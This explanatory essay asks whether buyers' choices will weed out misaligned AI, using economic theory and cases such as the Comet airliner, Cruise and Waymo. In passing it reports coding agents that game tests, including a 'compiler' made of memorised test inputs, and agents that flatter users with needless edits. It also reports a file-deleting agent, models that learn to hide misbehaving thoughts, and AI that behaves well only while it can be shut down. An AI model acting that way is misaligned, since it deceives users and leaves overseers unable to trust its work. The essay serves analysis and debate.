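# Will Market Selection Remove Misaligned AI Systems or Let Them Persist for Decades?

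## What does it mean for a market to weed out misaligned AI?

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues something other than what its users, its developer or society intend. Developers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, and people disagree about how much this will matter as companies sell such systems more widely. One optimistic view from economics, the filtering argument, holds that buyers' choices will remove misaligned AI systems without any other intervention. If a system does not do what people want, they will stop paying for it, and its maker will have to fix it or lose business to a better competitor. The argument relies on market selection, the process by which products and firms that buyers reject shrink or disappear while others grow.

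Buyers have abandoned some dangerous products almost immediately and kept buying others for decades after evidence of harm emerged. Much depends on whether buyers can see the fault and whether it harms them or someone else. Subtle misalignment is hard for a market to weed out because the system appears to work well in ordinary use.

### Misaligned with whom?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Those parties often want different things. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant, an AI system that writes and edits software, for a tool that gathers strangers' home addresses from the web, and it builds a good one. The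 assistant is aligned with its user but misaligned with society, and with its developer too if the developer's rules forbid such tools. If the developer has trained the assistant to recommend the developer's own hosting service where a cheaper one would do, the assistant does what its developer intends at the user's expense.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, compares alignment with the user to a car having a working steering wheel, and alignment with society to the car not being too loud or polluting too much. Drivers pay for steering, but neighbours who would like a quieter car are not party to the sale, so the argument that markets filter out misaligned AI starts out much stronger for alignment with users than for alignment with society. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, draw a similar distinction between "direct" and "social"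 alignment, though they merge the developer and the user into a single "operator". The buyer and the user can also be different people, since the manager who signs the contract in a large company may never use the assistant.

### A coding assistant with four faults

Suppose a company is choosing among four coding assistants, each with one fault. One ignores instructions, one flatters its user, one writes software that harms outsiders, and one takes shortcuts and hides them.

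A company that buys an AI system will notice disobedience sooner than other kinds of misalignment. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, allegedly deleted a developer's files in 2026, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covered the incident as a warning about AI agents. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, the agent had explicit instructions to modify only a test copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to an error with a kind of folder link, which would make it more a mistake than disobedience. A mistake is not strictly misalignment, since the system was pursuing the right goal badly. The distinction hardly matters to the buyer, who has lost the files, knows which product deleted them, and can easily download a rival product.

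Flattery is an odder case because the buyer sees the behaviour and may like it. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In a coding assistant, it can mean never declining to make a change. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes agents that kept editing code that was already sound, and none declined on the first turns. Before stopping, the most restrained agent had churned through about eight times as much code as the project originally held, and the worst more than thirty times as much. Someone has to review and maintain every needless edit, and any of them may break something that worked. A user who rates the assistant on the day of the edit does so before dealing with these problems.

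An assistant that harms outsiders may do its buyer no harm. If it leaves a security hole in a shop's website, thieves can steal card details from the shop's customers, who had no say in which assistant the shop bought. The shop may not know about the hole. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how programmers supervise coding agents, cites an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

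That leaves hidden shortcuts, which are a form of reward hacking: scoring well on a measure of success without doing the intended task. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far coding agents do this. They set thirty programming jobs, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of tests that it could run as it worked. The experimenters kept back a second set of tests, which required nothing new but combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping the results separately, while a held-out test would do both in one query. If s_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and s_test the share of held-out tests, the gap is

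Δ = s_val − s_test

and a program that really meets the specification should have a gap of zero. All the models could pass nearly all the visible tests. On jobs under 10,000 lines the worst gap was 21 percentage points. On jobs over 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning a program that passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. One supposed compiler turned out to be a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

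A gap of this kind does not prove that an agent was gaming the tests, because an agent that cannot design a large program will also pass the simple checks and fail the combined ones. Weaker models did have larger gaps. The buyer gets the same reassuring test report in both cases and often has little other evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also cites research in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

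### What the buyer can judge

Economists sort products by when the buyer learns their quality. A shopper can inspect clothes before paying, which makes them a search good. Wine is an experience good, a product whose quality the buyer learns by using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the usual example. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain it, a driver whose engine needed a small adjustment and got replaced outright sees only that the car runs again. (Many economists use the term in this narrower sense, where the buyer knows whether the problem has gone away but not whether the treatment was the right one.)

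A coding assistant has all three kinds of quality. Its price and the programming languages it supports are search qualities. Obedience is mostly an experience quality. Whether it takes hidden shortcuts is a credence quality, at least until the software it wrote fails in use, and by then the buyer may have trouble connecting the failure to the assistant. Flattery fits these categories poorly because the buyer experiences it but is misled by it.

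The distinction matters in practice because competition seems to affect the two kinds of product differently. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) ran a laboratory market with 936 participants. Buyers had either a minor or a serious problem and did not know which. Sellers knew, and could supply a cheap treatment that would not fix a serious problem. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds, so that sellers could build a reputation, did little for efficiency. Letting buyers choose among several sellers lowered prices and produced plenty of trade, but it did not raise efficiency because sellers often supplied treatment that was too poor to work. Liability, a rule obliging sellers to provide treatment good enough to solve the problem, did help. By contrast, in earlier experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which the same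 paper discusses, reputation improved outcomes and competition improved them further.

Buyers in the laboratory credence-goods market knew only how a seller had treated them, whereas people choosing an AI system can read reviews and test results, so the filtering argument might hold better in real markets than it did in the laboratory. Theory gives the argument qualified support. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) show that sellers will price and behave honestly if a few conditions hold, among them that buyers can verify what the seller did or hold the seller liable for inadequate treatment. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model customers who cannot assess the service they need before or after buying it, and find that no equilibrium is free of fraud.

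An externality, by contrast, is a cost that falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. Better information for the buyer does not fix it, because the shop owner could know all about the hole in the website and still prefer the cheaper assistant.

### Where selection can act

Before release, a developer trains and tests versions of a model and keeps those that do well. After release, buyers choose among competing products. Over a longer period, firms whose products sell badly run short of money and leave the market. The filtering argument is mainly about buyers' choices, but buyers can also affect what happens before release. Nielsen points out that firms often make a product safe before its first sale if they expect customers to punish them for dangerous products. He thinks some of the training methods that make chatbots behave acceptably are partly a response to this pressure.

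A developer can catch hidden shortcuts more easily than a customer can, because it can write held-out tests and look at how the model behaved in training. But it can discard only the models whose faults its tests detect. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models given extra training to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. If a developer's tests miss a fault like this, the model goes on sale with it and buyers have to find it themselves.

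Selection among firms is even less precise. A company can prosper with a flawed assistant if the assistant is fast and cheap, or if the company's other products make enough money. Competition can even penalize caution, since a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, as Bengio and colleagues note. A market can therefore be highly selective, with products failing every month, without selecting for alignment.

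### Persistence, and the difference between a model and a trait

Harmful products have lasted under four conditions, sometimes several at once. The harm may be an externality, falling on people other than the buyers, who then have no reason of their own to stop. Buyers may not see the harm because it comes late or is hard to trace to the product. They may face lock-in, where switching costs or the benefits of using what others use keep them with an inferior product. And sellers may manufacture doubt by deliberately making the evidence of harm look weaker than it is. Nielsen rightly objects to calling all such cases "externalities", as economically minded people tend to do, because some of the worst harms fall on the buyers themselves, slowly or in ways they cannot easily see.

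Cases can be compared by persistence, the time from the first credible evidence of a product's harm to the end of its general use. Measuring from the first evidence is fair to markets, since buyers can hardly reject a product for a harm nobody has discovered. But if no test ever exposed a fault in an AI system, that fault would have no measurable persistence, however long it did damage.

Developers replace AI models often, sometimes within months, so any one model will usually last only a short time. A trait, meaning a tendency that successive models share, can last far longer, much as leaded gasoline stayed in use for decades while car models changed. Traits carry over because training methods do. *Your Wish Is My Commit* attributes sycophancy to training that rewards responses human raters approve of, whether or not they are correct. If a developer retires a sycophantic model and trains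 its successor the same way, the successor will probably be sycophantic too. Hidden shortcuts also seem to carry over. Zhao and colleagues tested agents from several companies, including successive models in the DeepSeek and Kimi series, and even the strongest models still had a gap between their scores on visible and held-out tests.

### What would count as evidence

The cleanest test of the filtering argument would compare assistants that match in price and ability but differ in one fault. If the argument is right, the faulty assistant should lose customers as they gain experience with it, before a court or regulator steps in. Over several generations of models, the fault should also become rarer across the industry, as measured by tests that developers have not trained their models to pass. The argument would be weakened if a faulty assistant kept its customers after credible evidence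 of the fault came out, or if each new model inherited the fault while sales grew. The retirement of a single model, or the disappearance of a fault just after a new law, is weak evidence either way.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether a market weeds out bad AI systems, though it measures quality rather than alignment. Participants could hand decisions, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to an AI system they chose from a pool of ten, some of them bad. With no information about quality, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly over ten rounds. When the experimenters displayed each system's accuracy, participants avoided the bad ones at high rates, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.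 This is encouraging for the filtering argument where someone can measure the fault and publish the result, but discouraging where buyers have only their own experience. However, the experiment was designed to make learning from experience hard. It imitated a market so large that using one system taught a buyer little about the next, whereas a real customer can use the same assistant for a year and get to know it.

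Evidence from real products will be harder to interpret. In Zhao and colleagues' results, stronger models had smaller gaps, so buyers who only want the most capable assistant would also be choosing one that takes fewer hidden shortcuts. The filtering argument holds whether or not buyers care about honesty, as long as honesty and ability rise together. But the gap also grew with the size of the job, by about 27 percentage points at the 90th percentile for every tenfold increase in lines of code, and customers are giving agents larger jobs as the agents improve. Hidden shortcuts could therefore become rarer on every fixed task and still appear in customers' software as often as before.

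## Why might buyers be expected to reject misaligned AI?

Economists made a general version of the filtering argument long before AI systems were sold. Their models usually assume that firms maximize profits, although real managers rarely know enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that this ignorance need not matter much, because only firms that make money survive, whatever their managers were thinking. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. Soon the only travellers still driving are on that road, and an observer might mistake them for good planners. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used a similar natural selection argument to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits.

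The idea applies well to AI because developers have no dependable theory of how to align a system, and on Alchian's account they may not need one. If a dozen developers each try a different training method, and buyers keep only the systems that do what they ask, the surviving methods will be ones that work, even if nobody can explain why.

Alchian cautioned that selection only compares a firm with its actual rivals, so a firm can win without being good. If every coding assistant on sale flatters its users, the market leader will too. A firm can also survive for a long time by luck. In an example Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until the loser of the first toss draws level. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

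Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) reviews the models that later economists built to test Alchian and Friedman's claims, and concludes that selection works as the two expected in some economies but not in others. In one of Blume and Easley's own models, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because capital moving between firms changes both prices and which firms are most profitable. They also point out that investors with mistaken expectations may put money into inefficient firms. An AI developer funded by investors can probably ignore its customers for longer than one that depends on sales.

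### Paying for safety

Selection by profit favours safe products only if buyers will pay for safety, and economists who study risk have argued that they usually will. In *Market Incentives for Safety* (1985), the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that market dynamics do more than government edicts to make products and workplaces safer. He thought markets created effective incentives for safety in the vast majority of cases. *Risk and Responsibility*, a chapter of the 1987 *Economic Report of the President*, describes safety as a feature that people shop for, like durability, and says that companies with a reputation for unsafe products "face retribution in the marketplace".

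Neither work presents this as a universal rule. Viscusi considered federal regulation essential where market incentives fail. The 1987 chapter lists some likely failures: consumers may not be able to judge a risk, firms may ignore the harm they do to others, and courts may not be able to make firms pay for that harm. Its evidence on how people respond to risk is mixed. Cigarette sales per person fell by 8.9 percent in 1953–54, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer. But in 1984 only about one driver in eight wore a seat belt, even though people who wore one were less than half as likely to die in a crash.

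Even a perfect market would leave some faults in place. For almost all products, as Viscusi later wrote, removing every risk makes no economic sense, because at some point extra safety costs more than it is worth. Buyers might knowingly accept a slightly misaligned assistant if a better-aligned one cost much more.

### What a hidden shortcut is worth

A seller can often save money by breaking a promise that customers cannot check. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the prospect of repeat business is enough to prevent this. They assumed that courts enforce nothing and that managers place no value on honesty, which makes cheating harder to prevent. They also assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next purchase, which makes it easier to prevent.

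The logic is easiest to follow with numbers, and with discovery left uncertain. Suppose an AI developer earns 10 million dollars a year selling an honest product. It could earn 12 million by cutting a corner that customers cannot see, such as skipping an expensive round of alignment training. The developer values a dollar next year at 90 cents today (a discount factor of 0.9). In millions, honesty is worth

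10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100

If the developer cheats, there is a chance d each year that customers find out and its sales end. Cheating is then worth

12 / (1 − 0.9(1 − d))

If cheating has a 50 percent chance of being discovered each year (d = 0.5), it is worth about 22, and even a cynical developer will stay honest. If the chance is 1 percent a year, cheating is worth about 110, more than honesty. The two are worth the same when the chance is about 2.2 percent, at which discovery takes 45 years on average.

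This low threshold supports the filtering argument, because most buyers can be inattentive as long as someone, perhaps a journalist or a rival, has a modest chance of exposing the fault. But the argument depends on detection, and a developer can profit from a fault even if it is certain to be exposed eventually. If the harm always surfaces after exactly 18 years, the cheating developer collects 12 a year until then. Those earnings have a present value of about 102, slightly more than that of a lifetime of honesty.

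The threshold also moves a good deal if the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Yearly chance of discovery above which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.2% |
| After discovery, the developer turns honest and loses only a fifth of its honest profit | 11% |
| The developer values next year's profit at half of this year's | 20% |
| Honest profit is only 1 a year, and the shortcut still adds 2 | 22% |

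A developer therefore has less incentive to be honest when its customers are forgiving or when it is impatient, as a company is likely to be if it is racing rivals or running short of cash.

A central point of Klein and Leffler's paper is that thin profits give firms little reason to stay honest. In a perfectly competitive market, honest firms earn just enough to cover their costs. They have no future profits to lose, so cheating always pays, even if every customer will know about it by the next purchase. To keep a firm honest, customers have to pay more than the competitive price, a premium that Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money". The filtering argument therefore requires enough competition to give buyers alternatives, but not so much that honest firms earn no premium.

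Well-known AI developers have reputations to lose. Klein and Leffler explain spending on advertising and brand names as a kind of collateral, because it becomes worthless if customers leave. They also find that cheating is less of a problem when customers buy often, and many AI subscriptions renew monthly. However, this deterrent fails if customers cannot tell whose product was at fault, since the whole industry then shares the lost sales. For example, a passenger who gets bad advice from an airline's chatbot may not know which developer's model it runs on.

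### The premises of the argument for AI

Applied to AI, the full filtering argument needs six premises:

1. Misalignment makes the system worse for the person paying for it.
2. Buyers, or people they listen to, find the fault.
3. Buyers mind enough to leave, and are able to.
4. A better-aligned rival is on sale, at a price and level of ability that buyers will accept.
5. The lost business makes the developer fix the fault itself and not just its visible signs, or else puts the developer out of business.
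6. All this happens before the system does damage that nobody can undo.

Buyers could plausibly reject an AI system for an obvious fault, such as ignoring instructions, and for some less obvious ones. A large customer can run its own tests before signing a contract, and rivals have an incentive to publicize each other's failures. A market experiment by Erlei and colleagues suggests that buyers do not need to be experts if someone else can do the measuring.

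Most people who make market arguments about AI defend only some of these premises. One version is about whose values AI systems will end up with. Companies that ignore their customers generally lose out to companies that don't, and the law further constrains what companies can do, so customers and regulators should have more influence on how AI systems behave than their developers' personal opinions do. Proponents see no reason for this to stop as AI becomes more capable, since they expect it to improve gradually, without a single moment when one team builds the first general AI and fixes its values. This claim is weaker than the filtering argument because it assumes developers will have solved the technical problem of making systems behave as intended. Proponents also concede that AI development may be concentrated in a few large firms, which would make it harder for competitors to displace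 them.

Another version of the argument is aimed at developers who want to win the race to powerful AI. It holds that nobody will let a company deploy a system that is widely believed to have a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, and that a company could not sell a system throughout the economy without being able to ensure that it obeys the law. A company may then be held back by its inability to align its systems, and a convincing solution would be worth a great deal of money. People who argue this way expect pressure from governments, journalists and company boards as well as customers. They compare it to the start of the covid pandemic, when the United States went from near indifference to lockdown within weeks. They also think that current methods are not on track to align superhuman systems, so they are mainly arguing for spending more on the problem. But all this pressure depends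 on people suspecting that something is wrong. A company that solves only the problems that prevent a sale may convince everyone, including itself, that its system is safe.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that developers can correct misalignment as they find it. They were replying to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligent system. Barnett and colleagues answer that engineers made cars and planes much safer by releasing successive versions and correcting their faults. They expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, leaving time to correct it. They say language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released models,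 observed problems and patched them.

If Barnett and colleagues are right, developers can fix the faults they find and will have time to do it. But their account does not depend on buyers choosing between products, because a monopolist could patch its models in the same way. It also covers only problems that somebody observes. They themselves call sycophancy and reward hacking "certainly concerning", and buyers can mistake both for good service.

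Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that selection starts in training, long before a buyer sees the product. In a passage that appears in *Loss of control*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, they write that "secret murder plots aren't actively useful for improving performance" on the tasks people train AI systems to do. Pursuing a goal uses computation, so training should discourage goals that contribute nothing to the task. This is a good reason to doubt that training would produce elaborate plots, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would produce hidden shortcuts. A model that passes a test without doing the work earns the same reward as one that does it properly, so training may strengthen the habit. Belrose and Pope still put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 1 percent.

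According to 80,000 Hours, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that future AI systems will be tools under human control, not agents that pursue goals on their own. If so, buyers would not have to worry about AI systems with secret ambitions. They could still get a tool that flatters them or writes insecure software, so some way to filter out bad tools would still be needed. Companies also already sell coding agents that plan and carry out whole tasks by themselves.

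### When alignment costs money and when it pays

Whether a better-aligned rival can win customers depends partly on the alignment tax, which is the extra expense, delay or lost performance that comes with making a system aligned. A developer might incur it by testing for behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions, or by limiting what an agent may try while it is learning. In the numerical example above, the tax is the 2 million dollars a year that the developer saves by doing less to align its system.

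Sometimes alignment pays for itself, which some people in the field call an alignment windfall. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers they rate highly. The alignment researcher Jan Leike estimated that this training accounted for 5 to 20 percent of the total cost of an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. The expense was easy to justify because it made the product much more useful. Nathan Labenz, a volunteer who tested an early version of GPT-4 built only to be helpful, found it "totally amoral". It once proposed targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version to the public, so it had a business reason to train the model not to behave this way.

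Alignment windfalls, cases where alignment work makes a product more profitable, are the best commercial evidence for the argument that buyers will filter out misaligned AI. They give even a developer that cares only about money a reason to do this work. Research tools are one example. Scientists' reputations depend on the claims they publish, so a company can attract them with an AI assistant that breaks a literature review into small steps they can check.

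However, alignment work earns money only if customers notice the improvement or fear going without it. Training on human ratings, a likely source of sycophancy, can make a model both more obedient and more flattering, and both changes may increase sales. Competition pushes developers to cut costs, and the extra cost of aligning a model (the "alignment tax") is an obvious one to cut if customers can't see what it buys.

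### Hidden aims and missing incentives

In everyday terms, the filtering argument is that nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that also tried to disempower its owner. 80,000 Hours finds this unconvincing if future systems are good at hiding their aims. Companies under pressure to release new models could then sell a system that looked useful and harmless without discovering its aims. Attempts to fix the problem might make it worse, since OpenAI researchers found that training a model not to think about misbehaving can teach it to hide those thoughts while it continues to misbehave.

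Klein and Leffler describe a similar problem among ordinary firms. If a firm and its customers both know which year will be its last, no price premium can keep it honest in that year, because it has no future sales to protect. An AI system that behaved well only while people could shut it down would be in much the same position. Buyers could learn very little from its years of good service about how it would behave once people could no longer shut it down.

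Barnett and colleagues object that one could suspect anybody in the same way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence. This is a fair reply to claims that today's systems are secretly planning a takeover, and 80,000 Hours agrees that there is no substantial evidence of AI systems systematically trying to undermine human control. The reply is less convincing for claims about small deceptions, because there is specific evidence of those, such as the fake compiler in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

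Markets can fail to correct a fault even when it involves no hidden aims. Nielsen distinguishes the safety that markets supply from what he calls the non-market parts of safety, which companies have no short-term commercial interest in supplying. Many car makers, for instance, long opposed seat-belt laws. Markets work well when a danger harms customers quickly and visibly. Crashes ruined sales of the first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, and rival manufacturers learned from its failure. The harms that markets neglect tend to be slow, hard to measure or spread thinly over many people.

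Fixing a danger that customers notice can create a hidden one. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to CFCs, which solved that problem but damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to understand the damage. AI developers could similarly replace a visible problem with a hidden one if customers reject openly disobedient systems but accept agreeable ones that are wrong.

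Nielsen expects AI companies to work hard on the kinds of safety that customers want, which both reassures and worries him. Well-behaved systems attract more buyers, which speeds up development, and sales of fairly harmless early systems help pay for later ones that may be much more dangerous. He argues that the fastest-growing companies will dominate in the long run. They will support safety work that helps them grow and tend to suppress work that hinders growth, however good the intentions of the people involved.

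## When have markets removed dangerous products quickly?

Some dangerous products have gone out of use within weeks of the accident that revealed the danger. The Comet airliner and the Cruise driverless taxi are two of the clearest cases, although governments played a larger role in both than the filtering argument implies.

### The de Havilland Comet

The Comet, built by the British manufacturer de Havilland, entered service in May 1952 as the world's first jet airliner. BOAC, Britain's state-owned long-haul airline, scheduled 36 hours for the Comet's trip from London to Tokyo, compared with more than 86 hours for one of its older propeller aircraft. The Comet carried 30,000 passengers in its first year, and airlines could make money flying it with fewer than half the seats full.

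The first accidents gave airlines little reason to suspect the Comet's structure. Two Comets failed to take off, and investigators at first blamed the pilots. One of these accidents, at Karachi in March 1953, killed eleven people, and Canadian Pacific Airlines cancelled its remaining order. Two months later a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian inquiry blamed the weather and perhaps the pilot's handling.

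On 10 January 1954 another Comet broke up 20 minutes after leaving Rome and fell into the sea off Elba, killing 35. BOAC grounded its Comets voluntarily. A committee decided that fire was the most likely cause, engineers modified the aircraft, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a Comet crashed near Naples, killing 21. The whole fleet stopped flying at once, and the Comet lost its certificate of airworthiness.

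Engineers at a government laboratory then put a complete fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. It burst in June after the equivalent of 3,057 flights. The cause was metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated strain, which engineers did not yet fully understand. The aircraft lost off Elba and Naples had made 1,290 and 900 flights. In 1953, with the Comet already in airline service, de Havilland had put a section of fuselage through 16,000 pressure cycles. But its engineers had earlier subjected that section to unusually high pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal at its weak points, so the section they tested was stronger than the fuselages in service.

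The original Comet lasted 88 days after the Elba crash, if that crash counts as the first credible evidence of the fault. It lasted eleven months after the Calcutta crash, though investigators there did not consider fatigue.

The airlines did much of this themselves, cancelling their outstanding orders for the next version, the Comet 2, though no law required it. De Havilland's chief test pilot said that people from Boeing and Douglas, two of the rivals that learned from the crashes, privately admitted that the same thing would have happened to them.

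But BOAC, an expert buyer with strong reasons to want safe aircraft, also resumed Comet flights before anyone knew what was wrong with the plane. Grounding the fleet was costing it money, and national prestige was at stake. Finding the cause required a government laboratory and a naval operation that salvaged most of the wreckage from the seabed.

The Comet's later sales are harder to interpret. BOAC ordered 19 of the redesigned Comet 4 in March 1955, less than a year after the Naples crash, and airlines flew that version until 1981. De Havilland delivered only 76, while Boeing sold more than 800 707s. But the 707 was bigger, faster and cheaper to run, so it would probably have won most of the market even if no Comet had crashed.

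### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and several other American cities. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

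Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the car's first stop, and that it had heard about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report about the accident. It never resumed driverless rides for the public, and that December General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the service, stopped funding it.

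Customers played little part in removing Cruise's service. They had 24 days to leave before the service stopped, and for most of that time the public did not know about the dragging. General Motors' exit was closer to market selection, since the company cited the cost of expanding and growing competition, but by then the service had been off the road for more than a year.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has also had trouble with regulators but is still operating. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) includes a post by a passenger who described a car going through cones and speeding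 away from police, and who "felt utterly helpless". Waymo paused freeway rides, updated its software and began bringing the rides back in late July.

The fix did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and in a separate incident another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped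 for police hand signals.

Passengers kept riding on city streets, taking more than half a million Waymo rides a week, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. They may be right to keep riding, since the company calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. An independent study, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. However, Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautioned Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so past miles may be a poor guide to the safety of its current cars.

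| | Original Comet | Cruise driverless service | Waymo freeway rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible evidence of harm or danger | January 1954 (perhaps May 1953) | 2 October 2023 | By May 2026 |
| General recognition | April 1954 | 24 October 2023 | May 2026 |
| End of use | April 1954 | 26 October 2023 | Paused in May, resumed from late July, paused again in November |
| Who ended it | Airlines and the British government | State regulator, then the company and its owner | State regulator and the company; the pause may be temporary |

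Waymo probably survived because its freeway incidents in November caused no collisions or injuries, and because the regulator let it keep running a large business on ordinary streets. Customers did not cause the stoppage at either company.

### Companies that acted without an order

Some sellers have removed an ingredient because it worried customers, without a regulator forcing them to. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, cites Johnson & Johnson, which announced in 2012 that it would drop three kinds of ingredient from its products, including the antibacterial agent triclosan. Many shoppers also stopped buying aerosol sprays containing CFCs before governments banned them.

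This kind of pressure depends on what buyers believe, which may be wrong. Cato also cites Whole Foods, a grocery chain that decided in 2013 to require labels on genetically modified food. Some of its suppliers' sales rose 15 percent after they labelled their products as free of modified ingredients, though Cato says that fears about such food have no scientific basis.

Cato also argues that market forces probably did more than regulation to reduce accidental deaths, because American death rates from accidents fell for most of the 85 years after 1928, with no sharp break when Congress created the main safety agencies around 1970. The trend alone is weak evidence for this, since medicine and roads were improving over the same period and injured people could sue. Cato concedes that its argument fails for food supplements, whose makers face little regulation but don't do the rigorous private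 testing one would expect if the argument held.

### What a recall costs shareholders

Single cases cannot show how heavily markets usually punish a dangerous product. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, looked instead at what happened to share prices when American drug and car companies recalled products. Their method, an event study, compares the return on a company's shares around the announcement with the return that the wider market would lead one to expect:

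abnormal return = r − (a + b·m)

Here r is the return on the shares, m is the return on the whole market over the same days, and a and b describe how the shares usually move with the market. Suppose a company worth 10 billion dollars announces a recall and its shares fall 2 percent more than expected, a loss of 200 million dollars for shareholders. If the repairs will cost 50 million, investors must expect another 150 million of damage, possibly from lost customers.

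Jarrell and Peltzman found that shareholders lost much more from car and drug recalls than the recalls directly cost, which suggests that companies have a strong reason to avoid selling faulty products. But Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) corrected problems in the sample of car recalls and found little evidence of significant shareholder losses. They did not challenge the findings on drug recalls.

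Even the original result only partly reflects buyers' reactions. Share prices also fall because investors expect lawsuits and new regulations, and a regulator is often behind the recall. Jarrell and Peltzman also found that competitors' shares tended to fall, when they should have risen if customers had simply switched to safer rivals. This finding better fits Klein and Leffler's warning that a firm has less to fear from cheating when the whole industry shares the lost sales.

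### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Buyers can trace food poisoning less easily than a plane crash, because symptoms can take days to appear and the victim may not know which meal caused them. In January 1998, after a hidden-camera television report showed filthy kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades of A, B or C on cards to display in their windows. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but few diners saw the scores.

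Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the hygiene grade cards that restaurants in Los Angeles County began displaying in 1998. Cities in the county made the cards compulsory at different times, so the study could compare cities with each other as well as before and after the change. Inspection scores rose, and restaurants' revenue began to depend on their hygiene, rising by about 6 percent for those with an A and falling by about 1 percent for those with a C. Inspectors might have become more lenient because a bad score could now ruin a business, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records. Admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

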